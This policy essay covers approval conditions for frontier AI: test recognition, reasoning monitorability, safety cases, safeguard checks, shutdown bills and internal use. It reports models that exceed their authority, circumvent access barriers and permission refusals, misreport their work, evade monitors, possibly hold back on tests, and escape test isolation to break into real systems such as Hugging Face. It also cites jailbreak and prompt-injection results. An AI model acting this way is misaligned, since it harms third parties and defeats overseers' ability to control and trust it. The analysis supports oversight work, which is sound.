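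Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety document published with the model, reports that the model said it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often said it was being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

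METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's bad behaviour was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that telling whether a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

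OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would help, though developers can most easily count the cases in which a model writes that it suspects a test.

Test recognition does less damage to capability evaluations than to tests of how a model chooses to behave. Recognising a hacking test doesn't make a model better at hacking, so a high score is still evidence of its ability. A low score is less certain because the model could fail on purpose. Behavioural tests, such as whether a model deceives its users, depend on the model acting the same way when nobody is testing it.

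A test can also miss a problem because it doesn't resemble real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is good evidence that realistic tests can predict some of a model's behaviour.

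### Reading the model's reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will copy the answer" is easier to catch than one that copies it without comment.

Frontier models seem to be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that this has happened as models have grown more capable, and proposes that the first safety threshold focus on the problem. Pachocki had already acknowledged in early September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed made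 the same problem the focus of a letter to its board. OpenAI accuses them of improperly sharing sensitive information, but one of its research managers said he fully agreed with their recommendations.

Training can make a model's cheating harder to detect. If a grader penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing it. OpenAI's guidelines therefore call for hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally exposed reasoning to graders during training. At Anthropic, this happened in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found no clear decline in how well its affected models' reasoning could be monitored, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

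An approval condition that relies on a model's written reasoning should cover the training records as well as the finished model, because it is much easier for an examiner to check whether graders saw the reasoning during training than whether the reasoning is honest.

### A safety case in outline

A safety case combines all this evidence into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

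A case begins with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Suppose the main claim is that staff at an AI company can use a new model without much risk that it will secretly work against them. In November 2026 Apollo began assessing four claims of this kind inside OpenAI, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They could support a case like this:

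| Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, grading rules, records of changes during training | A flawed exercise that rewarded cheating |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Results of evaluations and simulated attacks | Signs that the model recognised the tests |
| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records | Gaps in what the monitor covers |
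| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Trials in which a model tries to hide a plan from the monitor | A model that carries out the plan without writing it down |

The claims depend on one another, and a list of test scores would not show this. Suppose monitors find no attempt at subversion in 100,000 internal sessions. If they would catch 80% of attempts, the 3/n upper bound on the rate of attempts is 3 ÷ 80,000, or about one in 27,000 sessions. If they would catch only 20% because the model's reasoning is hard to read, the bound is about one in 6,700. A weak fourth claim therefore weakens the third, even with the same monitoring records.

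On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It said these documents would ideally be full safety cases, but called such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to each new stage.

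Under the September guidelines, a second team member looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If a new problem may invalidate the case, such as a hole in the sandbox, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

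The rule requiring a dissent is probably the most valuable of these. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, even though it had a safety case. The official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the case had treated the work as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. Someone whose job is to attack the argument is more likely to notice such an assumption. But the dissenter, the training team and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, so a regulator would want an outsider to write a dissent too.

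In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Thezvi considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that they rely on lists of known risks, which are likely to have gaps.

### What an imperfect test can still catch

Approval tests can find a frontier model's common failures in very few trials, although ruling out rare failures takes millions. If a model exceeds its authority in 20% of difficult tasks, 30 independent trials have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. Even if the model recognised half the tests and behaved well in those, the chance would be about 96%.

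OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its tests found that the model exceeded its authority and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The tests could not have proved the model safe, but they gave OpenAI enough reason to hold it back.

A regulator can also require a safety margin, as the EU's Code of Practice does. Thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can find every capability that internet users will find after release, so thresholds should assume that others will get more out of the model. If a regulator considers a 40-hour time horizon dangerous and expects better harnesses to triple a model's horizon after release, it should act at about 13 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours is just below this, but the top of its range was 40 hours, so a cautious regulator would look more closely.

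A wide margin will catch some harmless models, so it makes more sense for the early threshold to trigger further tests or temporary limits than an outright refusal. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company extended strict monitoring to all Astra use involving tools once it decided that the model *might* have critical hacking abilities. It also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

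The claims that examiners can test today are limited to a named hazard and stated conditions. For example:

- With its safeguards off and the best available harness, the model could not complete any of 50 simulated attacks, each with a budget of $10,000.
- Ten experts could not get past the biological weapons safeguards in two weeks.
- In 3,000 varied trials that resembled real office work, the model never used a tool without permission, so its failure rate in such work is probably below 0.1%.

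Each claim has a clear failing result, and a second examiner could repeat the test. Nobody can yet test the claim that a model will never help cause a catastrophe, or that it has no hidden aims. A legislature worried about those dangers can restrict what the model can access and who may use it, without waiting for a test that could rule the dangers out.

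## Requiring a particular safeguard

A law can require a safeguard even when nobody can test for the danger it is meant to limit, because an examiner can still check the safeguard itself, such as whether the developer can switch the model off. How much the rule achieves depends on which safeguard it requires and how closely someone checks it.

### Six safeguards and how to check them

OpenAI considers two dangers from a model with Astra's hacking skills. People may misuse the model, or it may take unauthorised action by itself. Refusal training, classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access mostly deal with misuse. A shutdown mechanism and protection of the weights help with both.

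| Safeguard | What it protects against | Is it there and switched on? | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users who ask for harmful help | Send test requests to the released version | Let skilled attackers try with the other safeguards off |
| Input and output classifiers | Harmful requests that the model would answer | Send test requests from an ordinary account and read the logs | Attack the whole product, and count the harmless requests it blocks |
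| Account monitoring | Repeated attempts, or harm spread over many innocent-looking requests | Open test accounts that behave suspiciously | Measure how many the company catches, and how fast |
| Restricted access | Unvetted people using the most capable version | Compare the list of approved customers with the access records | Apply under a false identity |
| Protection of model weights | Theft of the model | Inspect the encryption and find out who holds the keys | Hire a team to attempt a theft |
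| Shutdown mechanism | A model that is already causing harm | Ask the company to stop a test copy without warning | Time how long every copy takes to stop |

Suppose a developer tells an examiner that a classifier screens every request for help with hacking. The examiner can find the classifier in the company's code fairly quickly, but the developer may have switched it off for certain customers. If a test request is refused, the examiner needs the logs to tell whether the classifier blocked it or the model refused by itself. Only a serious attack on the whole product can show whether the classifier is effective.

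The safeguards also depend on one another. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and the developer can't shut that copy down. A shutdown mechanism is of little use until someone notices a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal monitoring that alerts staff who can stop Astra's work. But OpenAI found that the model could sometimes evade these monitors when testers told it to. An examiner who timed only the shutdown would miss this weakness.

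### Approving the model and its safeguards together

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, as it had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An authority that could approve only the model itself would have to allow both products or neither, even though it could reasonably want to allow the one with stronger safeguards for everybody and the other only for vetted security teams.

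The same safeguard can also matter much more for one model than for another. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately tricky office tasks, with and without written instructions on when an agent must ask the user before acting. GPT-5.6 Sol did something harmful or unauthorised in 18.8% of cases without the instructions and 8.0% with them. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A rule requiring such instructions would have prevented more than half of Sol's failures but few of Astra's.

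An approval should identify the version of the weights, the safeguards and their settings, and who may use the product. Without that record, people can easily end up arguing about different products. In December 2026, British officials reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated network. OpenAI replied that the officials had tested a pre-release version, and that the released one had stricter safeguards and extra vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

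### What a test without classifiers measures

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested the model with its cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it completed a supply chain attack (an attack on software that other programs rely on) against a target outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of simulated runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

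Both percentages would fit a sample of 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If that was the sample, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. GPT-5.5's zero attacks would be weaker evidence, because a model with a true attack rate of about 6%, the same as Sol's, could also produce none in 48 runs.

The comparison is good evidence that Astra without classifiers was more likely than Sol to complete an unrequested attack in this setting. It doesn't show that Astra was more willing to attack, since Sol may have tried and failed at attacks that Astra could finish. It also doesn't show how often the released product would attack anyone, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour and a test with the classifiers off can't measure how well they work.

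Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked others. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

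OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. In one test, after a second model refused permission for an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, Sol tried to work around an access barrier or similar warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI ran these tests without its system-level safeguards too, so classifiers don't explain the disagreement. Differences between the scenarios probably do, since a model might respect a clear refusal but still overstep when its instructions are vague. A regulator who saw only one set of tests could easily misjudge which model needed more protection.

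The regulator would also want AISI's runs repeated with the classifiers on. If the classifiers stopped 80% of Sol's attacks, its rate would fall from 6.3% to about 1.3%. They would have to stop almost 96% of Astra's attacks to bring it down to the same rate. A rule that only required each new model to have the same safeguards as the last one could therefore leave the public with a more dangerous product.

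Testing with the safeguards off is still necessary, because it shows how much harm they have to prevent. In the December test, both Astra models took over the simulated network in every completed run and Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This result leaves little doubt that the models' safeguards matter, but it doesn't mean that the models could break into any company, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave them more access than AISI had intended.

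Testing AI systems without safeguards can itself be dangerous. In an earlier exercise, AISI ran seven models through 122 simulated attacks, and some of the agents took action against real people and organisations. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was not surprised, because AISI had deliberately disabled the classifiers and given the agents internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI turned off internet access for the December test. A law that requires tests without safeguards should also require this kind of isolation.

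### How well current safeguards hold

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the safeguards were improving. The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

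A safeguard that takes several hours to defeat is an obstacle for a casual user but not for a hostile government. That time also depends on the attacker's tools. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a technique, a safeguard that used to take an expert a day to defeat might be defeated much sooner, even if the developer had changed nothing.

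Test results also depend on how the tester counts attempts. OpenAI measured how well its models resist malicious instructions hidden in material they read, such as a web page. In its automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used a harder set of 1,810 attacks. Within 15 tries, an attacker succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios and against Sol in 27.0%. These figures support OpenAI's claim that Astra is much more robust. But a regulator should give more weight to the 8.5% figure than to the 99.79%, because an attacker can usually try again easily.

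A short inspection can also pass a weak safeguard. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer, and found two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts that CAISI's experts first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but found after more work that this was wrong. An examiner with a two-day deadline might have stopped at the first conclusion.

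Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. AISI tested this on protein models whose weights anyone can download, and found that it worked but that further training might undo it. Another safeguard, restricting access to a biology tool, does little good if a coding agent can rebuild the tool from the published paper, a task on which AISI has also tested agents.

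### Three versions of a shutdown rule

Legislators have worked out shutdown in more detail than any other safeguard. California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have barred a developer from training a large model until it could promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to write down in advance when it would do this, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model.

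Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Jackson reported that he objected mainly because it covered all large models regardless of risk, instead of high-risk models of any size. The shutdown requirement was therefore not his main reason for the veto. Two years later, after AI agents had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require a "kill switch", according to CalMatters.

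Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. Congress in July 2026. The bill covers companies that offer others an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US cloud prices, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A start-up that released its first large model in February 2027 and earned $2 billion from it that year would therefore not be covered until January 2028. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

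Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. DHS would also consider gentler steps, such as slowing a model or moving customers to an earlier version. The department's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would not be due for 180 days, so companies might have to build the mechanism before seeing them.

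If DHS determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a company to use any of these abilities, in proportion to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill sets no expiration date for an order.

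Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day in fines, and other violations up to $2 million. The larger fine would soon ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay than to comply, but DHS could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

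### Which incidents count

H.R. 9917 defines a covered incident as any of four events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing": a model sabotages a lawful shutdown, causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage in a way nobody intended, hides an ability or action from a monitor, or escapes control. The bill defines escaping control as pursuing a goal that the model's developer or operator did not intend.

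Tests are excluded for a good reason: examiners try to provoke bad behaviour, and developers would test less if every success could lead to a shutdown order. The exclusion suits AISI's simulated supply chain attacks, which harmed nobody, but the attack on Hugging Face also began inside a test and had a real victim. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not cover that attack. A government lawyer could reply that red-teaming, under the bill, takes place "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test.

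Broadband Breakfast also reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, and the model in that incident was unreleased. The bill's text is less clear, because it applies the condition of offering systems to the company and defines the technology only by its computing cost. An unreleased model might count if its developer already sold another large one.

The definition may be too broad outside tests. An office agent that gets around an access barrier to finish a report is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and Sol did something similar in most of OpenAI's test runs. A company with millions of users could have thousands of such events and would have to report each one within 15 days. The reports would be more useful if they were required only for serious harm or a serious attempt to cause it.

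### California's emergency orders

California's proposal of November 2026 would let officials issue an order before an incident occurs. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters describes the power as intended for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

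| Part | SB 1047, vetoed | H.R. 9917 | California's 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Starting to train a large model | Coverage for the basic duty; an incident for an order | Coverage for the basic duty; evidence of imminent danger for an order |
| Requirement | The ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly | The ability to stop, suspend or shut down a system | A verified containment protocol |
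| Evidence | A written protocol and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit | After an order, the company's confirmation and a government check | A demonstration that shutdown works |
| Who decides to shut down | The developer | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The developer, or state officials if it refuses |
| Consequence of a breach | A lawsuit by the attorney general | Fines of up to $2 million or $20 million a day | For the legislature to decide |
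| Consequence of silence | Training may begin | An unanswered appeal fails | The order stands until a court suspends it |

California's proposal has the best rule on evidence because it calls for a demonstration in advance that the safeguard works. H.R. 9917 doesn't require a drill, so the government might not learn that a safeguard is faulty until an emergency.

A drill should cover every copy of the model. Suppose a developer runs 35,000 copies on its own servers and 15,000 through a cloud company. It can stop its own in two minutes, but the cloud company needs an hour. If each copy takes one action a minute, the cloud copies will take another 870,000 actions in the last 58 minutes. SB 1047 used the word "promptly" but set no time limit, and people could have disputed whether its phrase "controlled by a developer" covered the copies in the cloud. A clearer rule would set a limit in minutes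 and make the developer responsible for its cloud partners.

### Name the safeguard or require the result

It is usually easy to check whether a developer uses a particular safeguard, but a law can keep requiring that safeguard after it has stopped working well. Suppose a legislature had required developers in 2025 to monitor their models' written reasoning, which was then one of the better ways to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI would comply by monitoring Astra's reasoning, although it is harder to monitor than Sol's. Developers would keep paying for a monitor that caught less, and might have little reason to build anything better.

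A rule could instead require a result, such as ten experts failing to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours. Developers could then choose their own methods, but the result would be hard to measure. A developer could pass with one team of testers and fail with a more skilled one. A new attack tool could also turn last month's pass into a failure. That failure would reflect a real increase in risk, but the developer could fairly complain that it had done what the law required. The law would have to specify the testers' skills, tools and budget, and someone would have to keep those specifications up to date.

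Legislators can avoid part of this choice by naming what a safeguard must do without naming the technique. For example, they can require that developers be able to stop a model, cut off an account, or protect the weights from theft, and these requirements are unlikely to go out of date. For refusals and classifiers, requiring a result makes more sense, because their presence alone proves little. SB 1047 combined the two approaches by naming shutdown and cybersecurity and adding a duty to take reasonable care to adopt other appropriate measures. Critics feared that the bill would stifle innovation and crush open-source AI, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. The open-ended duty gave developers some reason for concern, since they couldn't know in advance what a court would consider appropriate. Without it, though, a developer could have adopted the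 listed safeguards and ignored a danger they didn't address.

A law should also settle who may turn a safeguard off. Internet standards often make security mandatory to implement but let users disable it, which works because the users are the people it protects. A cyber classifier protects other people from the user, so it should be mandatory to use. Security teams still need exceptions, because a classifier that blocks attackers will also block some efforts to find and fix flaws. The law could allow exceptions for named, vetted customers but still require monitoring of their accounts.

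## When the requirement applies: training, internal use, release and updates

Most of the conditions described so far apply when a developer offers a model to customers. By then the developer has usually used the model internally for weeks or months, often with fewer safeguards than customers will get. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that an early version of Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months.

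| Stage | What can go wrong | Main rules in force | Can an official refuse in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model gets out of its environment or learns to cheat | California: follow your own framework. EU: notify the Commission | No |
| Testing | A model with its safeguards off attacks real systems | Mostly the developer's own framework | No |
| Internal use | Staff misuse the model, or it sabotages the company's research | California: manage the risk and send summaries to the state. EU: disputed | No |
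| Release | Customers misuse the model, or agents working for them cause harm | California: publish a report. EU Code: send a model report. China: file | In China, and in the United States by improvised means |
| Update | A change weakens a safeguard or adds a dangerous ability | California: a new report if the change is substantial. EU Code: an updated report | Usually not |
| Retirement | Someone steals the stored weights | EU Code: protect the weights until you delete or publish them | No |

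The best-documented AI accidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, when no official had a say.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. During training in May, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

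In early July, OpenAI closed off the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had found new routes. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged among roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many had an impossible task, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the software would score them.

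A condition on public release, however strict, would never have applied to this model. A condition on testing might have helped without requiring anything new. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimates that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though that may be generous because the estimate refers to the system it was running in August, after it had studied the attack. Monitoring is still a sensible requirement for tests. Classifiers are off in such tests, but monitoring that doesn't interfere with the model can stay on without lowering the score.

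OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of its models had each broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

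In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which its first search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the finished model in February, so customers had been using it for about six months before the company learned of the break-in. An examiner who approved the model in February would not have known about the break-in either, even with Anthropic's full cooperation.

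In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September, it had concluded that its models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and acted recklessly to finish the task. In a simulated task based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A rule requiring only sealed test networks would have prevented these break-ins but would not have made the models less reckless.

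The first account was hurried, and Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting it, but the need for a correction is a good reason not to rely on a developer's own explanation of an accident. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI limited their investigation to dates that excluded the earlier trouble in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR at least eight weeks. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations of root causes, with deep access to the developer's systems, to become normal, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The better model seems to be that of American air accident investigators, who decide the scope of their own inquiries and don't need the airline's permission.

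### Models that customers never see

Companies never release some of their models. In November METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the most capable one said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but this figure is weak evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews. METR's benchmarks gave firmer evidence that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions stopped METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

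If a model speeds up research that much, its developer may prefer to keep it from competitors. Delaney and colleagues expect this to widen the gap between internal and public models. A strict condition that applied only to release could widen it further, since a developer could avoid examination by using the model only internally.

An internal model can also have permissions that no customer's chatbot would get, such as changing the company's code or starting training runs. Delaney and colleagues worry that the model might sabotage the training of its successors, and that employees might steal it or use a version without safeguards. Both kinds of harm are hard for outsiders to notice.

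California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use. Large developers must review their safeguards before they decide to use a model "extensively internally", and must report on the risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, object that neither law defines "extensively". If 50 of a company's 3,000 employees run 10,000 copies of a new model day and night, this is a small trial by number of employees but probably the company's largest use of AI by number of copies. A three-month reporting interval is also long for a developer that finishes a model every month or two.

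In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) explains that it is an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and it generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. But the Commission's guidelines list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. The Act's preamble makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's next chatbot seems fairly essential to a product, but the developer could argue that this use is research, and a court may eventually have to decide.

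### Conditions on research

The simplest argument for imposing conditions before release is that a model can cause harm before then. Some bills in Congress would therefore have models tested before internal use, or make developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests running evaluations during training as well as after, so that developers find dangerous abilities sooner.

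OpenAI's new internal rules show what approval conditions might contain. The company now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this rule had existed in June, and the alert of 27 June had counted as severe, the staff on call would have needed to stop the test unless they could establish this in time. OpenAI can currently relax the rule at any time.

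Developers object that requiring approval would intrude on research, and they are right about ordinary experiments. If a laboratory started 200 experiments a week and each took an examiner two days to review, the regulator would need 80 full-time examiners for that laboratory alone. Most of the experiments would be harmless. In some of the others, researchers would be studying dangerous behaviour, which they have to provoke in order to understand.

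Other fields regulate risky research without approving every experiment. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. A drug company must file its plans with the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. An AI regulator could similarly check a test environment's isolation and monitoring, approve it once, and let researchers run what they like inside it. Test environments used by government examiners should meet the same standard, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by AISI, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

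Stopping research can also delay safety work. After its incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A decision on release would depend partly on such tests. OpenAI kept many of its Astra workloads paused until they met a new security standard, but moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. A regulator that ordered a pause could also let safety work resume first.

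The objection that regulators can't observe internal work is harder to answer. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model doesn't have the users, journalists and rival companies that look for faults in a public one, and that it may change continuously, without numbered versions for an examiner to request. The 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would let regulators demand a model's code and weights, but regulators would first have to know which company to ask, and the bill's penalties would apply only after external release.

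Disclosure would help a little. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report what their internal models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. Someone would still have to check these reports. Evaluators working inside AI companies could do this, much as government inspectors work on site at nuclear power plants.

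On-site inspectors would need good tools for reviewing records. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for closer review. A person reading one a minute would need about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude read them. But when Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Inspectors who depend on AI to read records could be misled in the same way.

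These difficulties affect some conditions more than others. An inspector can check a test network for an open internet connection in an afternoon, and a training run above a computing threshold is hard to hide from the chip supplier. It is far harder to tell whether a model has begun to sabotage research. It would be wrong to expect the same strictness at every stage, so a legislature might begin with secure testing and leave judgements about internal use to evaluators who already work on site.

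### Models that change every few weeks

Even a well-timed approval covers only the model the examiner reviewed. Regulators in other fields have handled later changes in very different ways.

The strictest approach is to approve one exact version. US federal agencies must use encryption software validated under a standard called FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests a particular version on particular systems, and the certificate names both. If the maker later fixes a security flaw, the certificate doesn't cover the fixed version. NIST treats data encrypted with unvalidated software as unprotected, so an agency may have to choose between a validated version with a known flaw and a fixed version that isn't validated. NIST has a quicker route for fixes to published flaws, but full validations have often taken more than a year.

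Suppose an AI regulator worked this way, with a 60-day review, and a developer updated its model every three weeks. When the approval arrived, two newer versions would be ready and a third would be three days away. The developer could keep selling the approved version, with any jailbreaks discovered in the meantime, or fix them and lose its approval.

American medical device law lets manufacturers get some updates approved in advance. Since December 2022 a manufacturer has been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For software that looks for strokes in brain scans, a plan might allow retraining on new scans as long as the software still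 found at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. Using the software to look for tumours would need a new application.

For an AI model, a plan could let the developer retrain a classifier every three weeks, provided that the new version blocked at least as many attacks as before and no more harmless requests. But changes to a general-purpose model can have unplanned effects. For example, training a model to write better code may also make it better at breaking into computers. The plan would therefore have to require tests for dangerous abilities after every significant change, including changes meant to improve something else.

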